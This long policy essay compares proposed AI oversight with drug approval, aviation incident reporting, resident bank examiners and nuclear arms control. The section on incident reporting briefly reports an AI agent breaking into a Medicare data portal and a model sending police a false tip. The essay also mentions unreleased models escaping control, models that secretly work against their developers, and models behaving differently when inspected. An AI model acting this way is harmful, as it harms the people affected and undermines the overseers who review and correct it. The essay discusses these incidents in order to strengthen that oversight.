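Thalidomide tested this system in September 1960, when an American company applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. She was worried about nerve damage and at first had no evidence that the drug harmed unborn children. In November 1961, while the application was still pending, doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide. The usual count for the United States, where the manufacturer had given the drug to doctors for trials, is 17.

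This is unusually good evidence that review before release can prevent harm, because the same drug reached countries with different rules in the same years, and West Germany and Britain had no comparable review. But the American system depended on a stubborn reviewer, and it worked because the delay allowed time for people in other countries to discover the danger. If every country had waited, a trial would have had to reveal the birth defects.

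Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove a drug effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval however long it took. Senator Estes Kefauver had already been investigating drug companies' prices and claims, and the scandal gave him the votes for the bill. The efficacy requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. It was still useful, because when the FDA reviewed drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

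### How these histories count against SB 1047

*Boiler Wrecks* uses both histories to argue that SB 1047 was too weak. It compares the bill to the 1838 Act because both left technical details for later. SB 1047 would have delegated many of these details to a state agency and the Board of Frontier Models.

This comparison is not very convincing. The 1838 Act failed because it left the details to scattered inspectors who had no common standard and often no expertise. A specialised board is closer to the Steamboat Inspection Service, which *Boiler Wrecks* praises. Congress gave that service broad power to make rules, and the paper also recommends rules that regulators can update. The paper's objection works better as a warning about who would sit on the board and whether they would know enough.

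The next objection is that SB 1047 measured inputs instead of capabilities. It used training operations and cost to determine which models to cover, much as the 1906 Act focused on a medicine's contents instead of its effects. But accurate labels were a large part of what the Act required from companies, while the inputs in SB 1047 only determined which developers had to assess their models' dangers. Cosmetics are a better parallel. In the 1930s an eyelash dye called Lash Lure blinded at least one woman, and the FDA could not seize it because it was not a drug. Similarly, SB 1047 would not have covered a dangerous model trained below its thresholds.

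*Boiler Wrecks* also correctly objects that SB 1047 did not require an official to find a model safe before its release. This made the bill weaker than the drug law of 1938, but it was still much stronger than the law of 1906. The bill forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required yearly outside audits and let the state's attorney general sue.

The last objection is regulatory capture, in which firms bend a regulator or a rule to their own interests. *Boiler Wrecks* warns that AI companies would influence the Board of Frontier Models as the packers had influenced meat inspection. But the big packers eventually supported the meat inspection law, whereas OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Large companies do not usually fight a law that they expect to protect them from competitors, though they might still try to influence the regulator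 after the law passed.

### Why the same bill can look too weak and too strict

*Boiler Wrecks* also uses the Red Flag Act to warn that SB 1047 might do too much. Its cases were all chosen because they had gone wrong, and are grouped by how they failed. A few failures chosen this way do not show whether first laws are more often too weak or too strict, or how often they work. Finding out would require listing the first laws on many new technologies before looking at the results.

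The cases are more useful for showing why the laws worked badly. The Steamboat Act of 1838 was too vague, and few competent people were available to apply it. The Red Flag Act was too exact, because it set speed limits that no official could raise as vehicles improved. SB 1047 had some of each fault. No agency could change its cost threshold, and its standard of "unreasonable risk" left a great deal to judgement. Legislators could correct both by letting an expert agency update the threshold and publish tests for the risk.

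For this reason, it is better to compare an old law with one clause of a bill than with the whole bill. A reader has little basis for choosing between "SB 1047 is another Red Flag Act" and "SB 1047 is another Steamboat Act." Readers can check more specific claims, such as "this threshold can't be updated" or "nobody competent will check this assessment," and drafters can act on them.

### From the "FDA for AI" to the MONITOR Act

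Some people want AI law to start with an equivalent of the 1962 drug law. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in a 2017 article, and the idea spread after ChatGPT's release. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, called for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" before Congress in 2023. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) also lists Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, among those who have proposed licensing for advanced AI.

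In a paper with Carson Ezell, Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, defines "approval regulation" as a system in which a firm must test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The regulator's veto leads to more testing, because the regulator usually demands more evidence than the firm would have gathered for itself. The firm also has reason to behave well, since it will need approval for its next product. Most of the expense comes from the tests rather than the official decision.

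The Trump administration considered the idea in 2026. In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said AI models should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The White House chief of staff reportedly played down his remarks inside the administration. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*, a redrafted order ruled out mandatory licensing, but David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, still feared voluntary reviews would become mandatory. When the president signed an order on 2 June, Sacks said it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, as NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported.

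Within weeks the government used export controls to bar foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable and Mythos, even inside the United States. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it shut the models down. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, calls this a licensing system in disguise. He opposes an FDA for AI because he expects it would suffer regulatory capture and punish companies that politicians dislike. But he thinks the informal system may be worse, because the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, while nobody outside the government knew why it considered Fable too dangerous or what would make the model safe.

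Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime for advanced models that would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Independent organisations would test the models, and a new federal regulator would decide whether to approve them. The table compares the bill with SB 1047 and the three stages of American drug law.

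| Law or bill | What happens before release | Who decides whether the product is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 Act | Nothing | The company, unless the government wins in court later |
| 1938 Act | The company submits evidence of safety and waits, normally 60 days | The FDA, if it objects in time |
| 1962 amendments | The company submits evidence of safety and efficacy and waits for approval | The FDA |
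| SB 1047 | The developer assesses its own model | The developer, subject to audits and lawsuits |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations test the model and the developer waits for approval | The new regulator |

The MONITOR Act would have outside organisations test AI models, whereas a drug company runs or pays for its own trials and the FDA examines the data. Outside testing should make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result. The choice of testers is important, though, because a tester that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient. Steamboat inspectors had the same conflict of interest between 1838 and 1852, when they collected their fees from the boat owners.

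Critics of the White House's informal reviews have some reason to prefer a statute like this one, with published standards and a right of appeal. But Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that mandatory vetting would add little security and significantly harm innovation and competition. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* raises a constitutional objection that drug law never faced. It argues that because AI models produce speech, making a developer wait for permission could be a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs, which American courts very rarely allow.

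### What delayed drugs cost

Patients can also die waiting for a drug to be approved. These deaths are harder to see than those from a steamboat explosion, because nobody can say which patients would have lived if the drug had arrived sooner. Regulators are more likely to face a congressional hearing for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one. Critics argue that this makes the FDA too cautious.

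The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argued that requiring officials' approval had held back promising medicines and would do the same to AI. It did not estimate the size of the effect on medicines, but economists have tried to. Sam Peltzman, who also doubted car safety rules, reported in 1973 that new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year after it. He concluded that the law had harmed patients more than it had helped them. But drug research also became less productive in Britain, which did not have the American law, so the law can't have caused the whole decline.

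Estimates for single drugs are more dramatic and less reliable. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Safer drugs of the same type did save lives, so Wardell was right about the benefit of the treatment, but delaying practolol also spared Americans serious injuries.

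The best figures come from the period after 1992, when drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and approvals became much faster. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe was about 56,000 years. Even the least favourable of these figures give a net gain of about 84,000 years.

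This is strong evidence against slow reviews, but not against requiring review at all. The FDA still required proof of safety and efficacy after 1992, and patients benefited because it had enough staff to examine the proof quickly. The lesson for an AI regulator would be to pay for expert staff from the start and set deadlines, but to avoid the 1938 law's rule that approval became automatic when a deadline passed.

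AI medical devices already have to wait for the FDA. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) cites a review that found that 97 per cent of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and only 8 per cent in the United States. DermaSensor, which helps family doctors detect skin cancer, reached patients in Europe and Australia three years before the FDA authorised it. These figures show a delay, but not how many patients it harmed. That depends on how well the devices work, and Europe may have let in some that work poorly.

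Delaying a general-purpose model would probably do less harm per day than delaying a new cancer drug, because customers could keep using the previous model, while some patients have no other treatment. The harm would grow if new models were speeding up medical research, or if foreign developers released equally capable models in the meantime. It would also depend on the length of the review, since a few weeks of testing is a much lighter burden than the years a drug spends in clinical trials.

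### A fixed molecule and a model that changes

A drug company asks permission to sell a particular molecule, at a stated dose, for a stated disease. The FDA can weigh the benefit to patients against the side effects. It knows many of the side effects to look for, such as liver damage, and how to estimate their frequency from a trial. All patients in the trial take the same substance, so researchers can combine their results.

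A general-purpose AI model has no single use to weigh its risks against. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* asks what it would mean to prove such a tool safe. The same model may help one person write a letter and another break into a bank. A regulator that tried to approve a chatbot one task at a time would never finish, and the FDA's treatment of medical AI suggests how slow that approach could be. RealClearHealth reports that Harrison.ai's software can identify 124 findings on chest X-rays abroad, but the FDA has authorised it for only five.

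Drugs are not always used for their stated purposes either. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed, and about a fifth of prescriptions are for such purposes. But the patient still needs a prescription from a doctor, who has professional training and can be sued. AI has no equivalent of the prescribing doctor, and Carpenter and Ezell stress that drug approval relies on such institutions, which grew up alongside it.

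A model can also change after approval. Customers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Either can make it more dangerous, and the regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Developers could hardly repair a fault if every change needed approval, but approval would soon mean little if no change did. Carpenter and Ezell add that changes to models make it harder to learn from experience, since an incident with one version may not be informative about another.

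Part of this difficulty goes away if the regulator asks a narrower question than whether a model is safe. It could test for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and leave ordinary uses to other laws. It could also require a new test after any change likely to affect those dangers. This would resemble the hydrostatic test for boilers more than the approval of a medicine. Inspectors used that test to check whether a boiler held at a given pressure, not to judge the voyage itself. The boiler test was more dependable, however, because a boiler can't behave differently when it is being inspected, and engineers knew what kind of failure to look for. Carpenter and Ezell warn that testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined.

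Release may also be the wrong moment for the main check. A drug that fails its trials is shelved and unlikely to hurt anyone, but an unreleased AI model can do harm if someone steals it or the developer uses it carelessly inside the company. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run. The SAFE AI Act, the rival bill in Congress, would have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally, as well as before release.

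Other dangers will appear only after release. Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, a study of British regulation for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argue for monitoring AI systems in use, because their behaviour can change with new data and a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. Drug regulators have often monitored products poorly after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator could require such studies as a condition of continuing to sell a model, but only if it were willing to withdraw a product that many businesses relied on.

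## Aircraft and banks: accident investigators and resident examiners

A new airliner, like a new drug, needs official approval before an airline can use it. Aviation authorities also learn a great deal once it is in service, because airlines must report failures and a separate agency investigates crashes. Bank supervisors go further and station their own staff inside the largest banks. In autumn 2026 AI companies began to let outside evaluators work in their offices, and Anthropic cited bank supervision as the precedent.

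### How aviation learns from failures

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new aircraft design after the manufacturer shows by analysis and tests that it meets published standards. Under one standard, a failure that would stop an airliner from flying and landing safely must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would have a given failure about once in 333 years. The limit is so low because an airliner has many parts that could fail.

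Certified aircraft still fail in ways nobody predicted. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. Pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence, through a system set up after the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The plane descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

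The FAA set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the programme the next year. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and a pilot who reports within ten days usually escapes a penalty for an accidental breach of the rules. The programme has received more than two million reports.

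The NTSB investigates accidents and can compel companies to produce evidence. It can't write rules or fine anyone, and American courts do not admit its reports as evidence in claims for damages. The FAA must respond to the NTSB's recommendations but may reject them. Because the two agencies are separate, the NTSB can blame the FAA's own rules for a crash.

Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22, an improvement of more than 7 per cent a year. Better engines, radar and flight simulators account for part of this. The steepest fall also came early, before confidential reporting existed. The insurer Allianz counted about 40 fatal accidents per million departures in the United States in 1959 and fewer than two ten years later.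 Reporting and investigation probably did most to keep the rate falling once the obvious faults were gone.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that taking all this work back would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

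The MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing made the program about four times as powerful and extended it to low speeds, but sent the FAA no certification documents describing the change. Some FAA test staff knew, but key certification engineers later told the inspector general that they had not known.

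In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and saved the flight by cutting power to the motor that MCAS controlled. They left this out of their written report, and the mechanics worked on another problem. After the crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

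The MAX is better evidence of particular weaknesses in delegation than of a problem with delegation itself, since manufacturers' employees had done certification work for decades while flying became safer. One weakness was that the FAA's engineers were judging a version of MCAS that Boeing had since changed. An AI law that relies on developers' own assessments has the same weakness if a developer can change a model without telling whoever reviewed it.

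### What resident bank examiners do

American bank examiners work for public agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps resident teams at the largest ones. By law, the examiners can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can share confidential advice from its lawyers with them without losing the right to withhold that advice in court.

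Examiners report to their agency, which rates the bank and tells its board what to fix. If the bank doesn't comply, the agency can order it to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing because the bank's staff had opened accounts customers had not asked for. The restriction lasted until 2025.

The public sees very little of this. Ratings and examination reports are secret, and a bank that published its own would break the law. Supervisors fear that bad news about a bank could start a run on it.

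The OCC gets its money from compulsory fees that it sets for the banks it supervises. A bank that dislikes a finding can't respond by paying less, though for many years it could look for a more lenient supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision by changing its legal form. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. To limit conflicts of interest, the law makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have recently examined.

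Examiners who work inside a bank can still miss trouble. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades made largely in London. The New York Times reported that about 110 federal examiners were working at the bank, but none in the offices of the unit responsible.

Examiners noticed many problems at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had $209 billion in assets and had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors started drafting an enforcement agreement over its weak management in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed. Some staff told the reviewers that they had needed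 more evidence to justify acting than in the past.

The dispute over how readily examiners should criticise banks has resumed. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. She thought the policies could obstruct the oversight banks need as AI increases their risks.

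### METR at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. He said the idea "has precedent in the banking industry", in a passage quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, had begun work, and likened the team to resident bank examiners. Six METR employees have desks and equipment from Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

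The evaluators have access similar to that of bank examiners, but their legal position is completely different. METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. It can't question staff under oath, fine the company or delay a model, and Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR was once more modest about its role, explaining in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight".

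Unlike bank examiners, METR has the right to tell the public what it finds. Anthropic can't veto its reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions. An early report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

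Readers of that report therefore know METR's conclusions but must trust it on much of the evidence. The public must also trust bank examiners, and learns even less from them, but the examiners' agency can act on what they find. METR can only publish, so its work has an effect only if Anthropic, customers or legislators respond.

Critics also doubt that METR and similar groups are independent. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. He argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds that the same names recur across the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations that includes METR. He says many of these organisations grew with funding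 from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. These ties do not show that any finding was too lenient. Banking has a similar problem, because people who understand a large bank have often worked in one, but the law limits bank examiners' ties to banks and an agency enforces those limits.

METR is in a stronger position on funding. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that it accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies supply access and free use of their models. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent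 evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better.

The OCC's fees suggest that industry money is tolerable if the company can't choose, dismiss or underpay the examiner. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted meets only part of that condition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who hoped for next year's contract would still have the same conflict of interest as the early steamboat inspectors.

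### OpenAI's agreements

Sam Altman also promised employee-level access in September 2026. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fell short.

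*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on any request for further access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

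Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can talk to employees, but terms quoted by Mowshowitz bar them from publishing anything based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. This arrangement is the furthest of the four from bank examination, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

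| Reviewer | Basis for access | Works for | What the public learns | Response to a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident bank examiner | Law, and the bank cannot refuse | A federal agency | Very little, because reports are secret | Orders, fines, removal of executives, limits on growth |
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with the company | A nonprofit | Published conclusions, with redactions | Publication |
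| Transluce at OpenAI | Agreement with the company for six weeks | A nonprofit | A report on released models, with redactions | Publication and a report to the board's safety committee |
| Evaluators under the draft SAFE AI Act | Law, if Congress passes the bill | The federal government | Not specified in the sponsors' announcement | Civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model |

### The SAFE AI Act

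The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision because the evaluators inside AI companies would work for the government. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Unlike the rival MONITOR Act, the bill does not rely mainly on approval before release.

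Legal powers would close the largest gap between METR and a bank examiner, but the failure of Silicon Valley Bank suggests that they would not be enough. The bank's supervisors had strong powers and used them too slowly. The bill would work better if it set a deadline for fixing each finding and named the official who must act when a company misses it. An emergency power does not help much with problems that worsen slowly, because the danger may not look immediate on any given day.

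The government would also have to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. That delay gives the government some time to hire but leaves voluntary agreements in place until then.

### Reporting AI incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting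 the tip "unacceptable".

Delays like these matter most when other companies could make the same mistake, as in the six weeks between the United near miss and the TWA crash. In a letter to the Senate, ARI and other organisations complained that companies had "not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for mandatory, independent audits.

California's frontier AI law gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's limit is 72 hours. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that exposes data but hurts nobody would probably not count. In aviation, near misses provide much of the useful information.

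A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't speed up detection. Nobody overlooks an airliner crash, but an AI agent can misuse a website for weeks before its developer notices. Developers would therefore need a duty to monitor their agents as well as to report incidents. The 72-hour limit in Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. According to Bot Mutiny, it applies to evaluators who find an imminent risk and starts when they finish their assessment.

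AI has no counterpart to NASA's confidential reports. An engineer who accidentally gave an agent too much access has good reasons to stay silent, and a company may fear that a report will help its competitors or lead to a lawsuit. A neutral body that removed names before sharing reports could help with both problems. It would need some limit on penalties for honest mistakes, and legislators may find it hard to grant that protection to very rich companies. AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB. In July 2026 METR set out the questions an outside investigation of an AI incident should answer and the access it might require, but investigators currently get that access only if the company agrees.

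### The Ada Lovelace Institute's comparison

Two years before these agreements, Davies and Smakman studied other regulated sectors for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They commissioned experts to write case studies of how Britain regulates medicines, financial services and carbon emissions. For each case study, the experts answered the same five questions, about regulation's aims, methods and public benefits, who bears its costs, and how restrictions affect research and the market. They drew on interviews, workshops and published research. Davies and Smakman then looked for themes across the case studies.

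They concluded that voluntary schemes are no substitute for public oversight by regulators with real enforcement powers. They also wanted regulators and independent bodies to lead the development of tests, so that companies could not design tests to suit themselves. By that standard, the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI are a useful start but can't replace a regulator.

Davies and Smakman also warned against giving a safety regulator a second duty to promote innovation or growth. In the sectors they studied, such duties could compromise safety without much public benefit. Aviation was not one of those sectors, but it offers some support. The FAA had a legal duty to promote air travel as well as police it until 1996, when Congress removed the duty to promote after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. But the change did not stop the FAA from relying on the manufacturer when it approved the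 737 MAX two decades later.

They also propose an ombudsman to handle individual complaints and tell regulators about the problems these reveal. This would help someone refused a loan by a faulty AI system more than it would help with a danger inside a developer's office. The study is more useful for such practical ideas than as proof of what works. It covers only sectors in one country that people already compared with AI, and three case studies can't separate the effect of a rule from the other differences between medicines and banks.

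### What AI lacks

Aviation has accepted measures of failure, such as fatal accidents per million departures. Calculating an equivalent for AI agents requires knowing how many tasks they performed and how many failures went unnoticed. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that researchers also disagree about how well current tests measure danger. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

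Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them, much as auditors do. One of the claims Apollo is examining at OpenAI is that training did not encourage a model to undermine its developer. That claim is clear enough to test, but it includes no number comparable to one failure in a billion flight hours. Even an agreed number can mislead. Silicon Valley Bank's official capital looked adequate because the rules let the bank leave out the fall in the value of its bonds.

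AI models also lack a stable design. An aircraft certificate covers a particular design, and the manufacturer needs approval for major changes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of finished models could not have caught some recent incidents, which began much earlier in development. In this respect AI is more like a bank, whose loans and deposits change daily. Supervisors examine banks on an ongoing basis, so resident examiners are a better precedent for frontier AI than aircraft certification.

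The missing regulator is the easiest of the three to supply, because Congress could create one by law. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. When the FAA grounds an aircraft, it publishes its reasons, and the manufacturer learns what it must fix before the aircraft can fly again. The export controls on Claude Fable and Mythos came with no such published standard.

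## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

A national regulator can ground an aircraft or examine a bank, but it has little power over an AI model that a company trains abroad. People who want worldwide control of AI therefore often compare it to nuclear weapons, whose control governments have been negotiating since 1946. Opponents of strict AI rules compare AI to nuclear power instead. They say that excessive safety rules made reactors too expensive to build and left the world burning coal.

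### How researchers use the comparison

For her 2025 review, Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that combined "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "arms control", then followed up reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She left out those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or made no recommendations for AI. The remaining 43 works dealt with four problem areas:

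- the early years of a powerful technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control
- international security, including arms races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and arms control treaties
- safety regulation within a single country, including risk management, incident reports and liability for accidents

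Her review concludes that the comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. The review is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but weaker evidence that their advice is sound, because her selection rules favoured people who had found a lesson in that history. She also notes that the nuclear age happened only once, a problem that no selection rule could solve.

### The Baruch Plan

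In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the American government that inspections alone could not stop countries from making bombs. If a country ran its own uranium plants, it could divert material or expel the inspectors. The committee proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run the dangerous plants.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. On 30 December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

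Some researchers find the episode encouraging. Zaidi and Dafoe, in one of the works Hatz reviews, describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period of openness to drastic proposals, and Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea of international control for AI. But proposals that are taken seriously can still fail. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), American international lawyers discussed an international military force in detail in 1944, but enthusiasm for it waned within months.

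*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty on AI far more capable than people. Its commentary cites precedents for many of its articles, but only to show that governments could carry out such measures, not that the measures would work. The Baruch Plan is even weaker evidence, because governments never carried it out.

Others read the plan as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will likewise reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This is plausible, but Cold War tension, secrecy and American domestic politics also hurt the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he might have refused a fairer plan too. The safest conclusion is that a one-sided offer gives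 a suspicious rival an easy reason to refuse it.

### What an "IAEA for AI" would inspect

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of the company's leaders, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI. The IAEA dates from 1957 and also promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, but they had its inspections in mind. These work roughly as follows:

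1. A country without nuclear weapons joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, and agrees to accept inspections of all its nuclear material.
2. It declares its material and facilities to the agency and keeps accounts of every movement.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count fuel rods, take samples, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits.
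4. If the country has signed an additional agreement, available since 1997, inspectors can also visit places it has not declared and test surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium.
5. If the country cannot explain a discrepancy, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions.

The agency created the additional agreement after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme. The inspectors had been counting the material that Iraq declared, which gave them no way to detect material it had not declared.

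An AI agency could follow a similar procedure. Countries would declare their large data centres and training runs, and inspectors would check the declarations against chips, electricity use and records. OpenAI's leaders wanted the agency to inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they could deploy a model. OpenAI's leaders would have exempted models below a high threshold from licences and audits, and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say.

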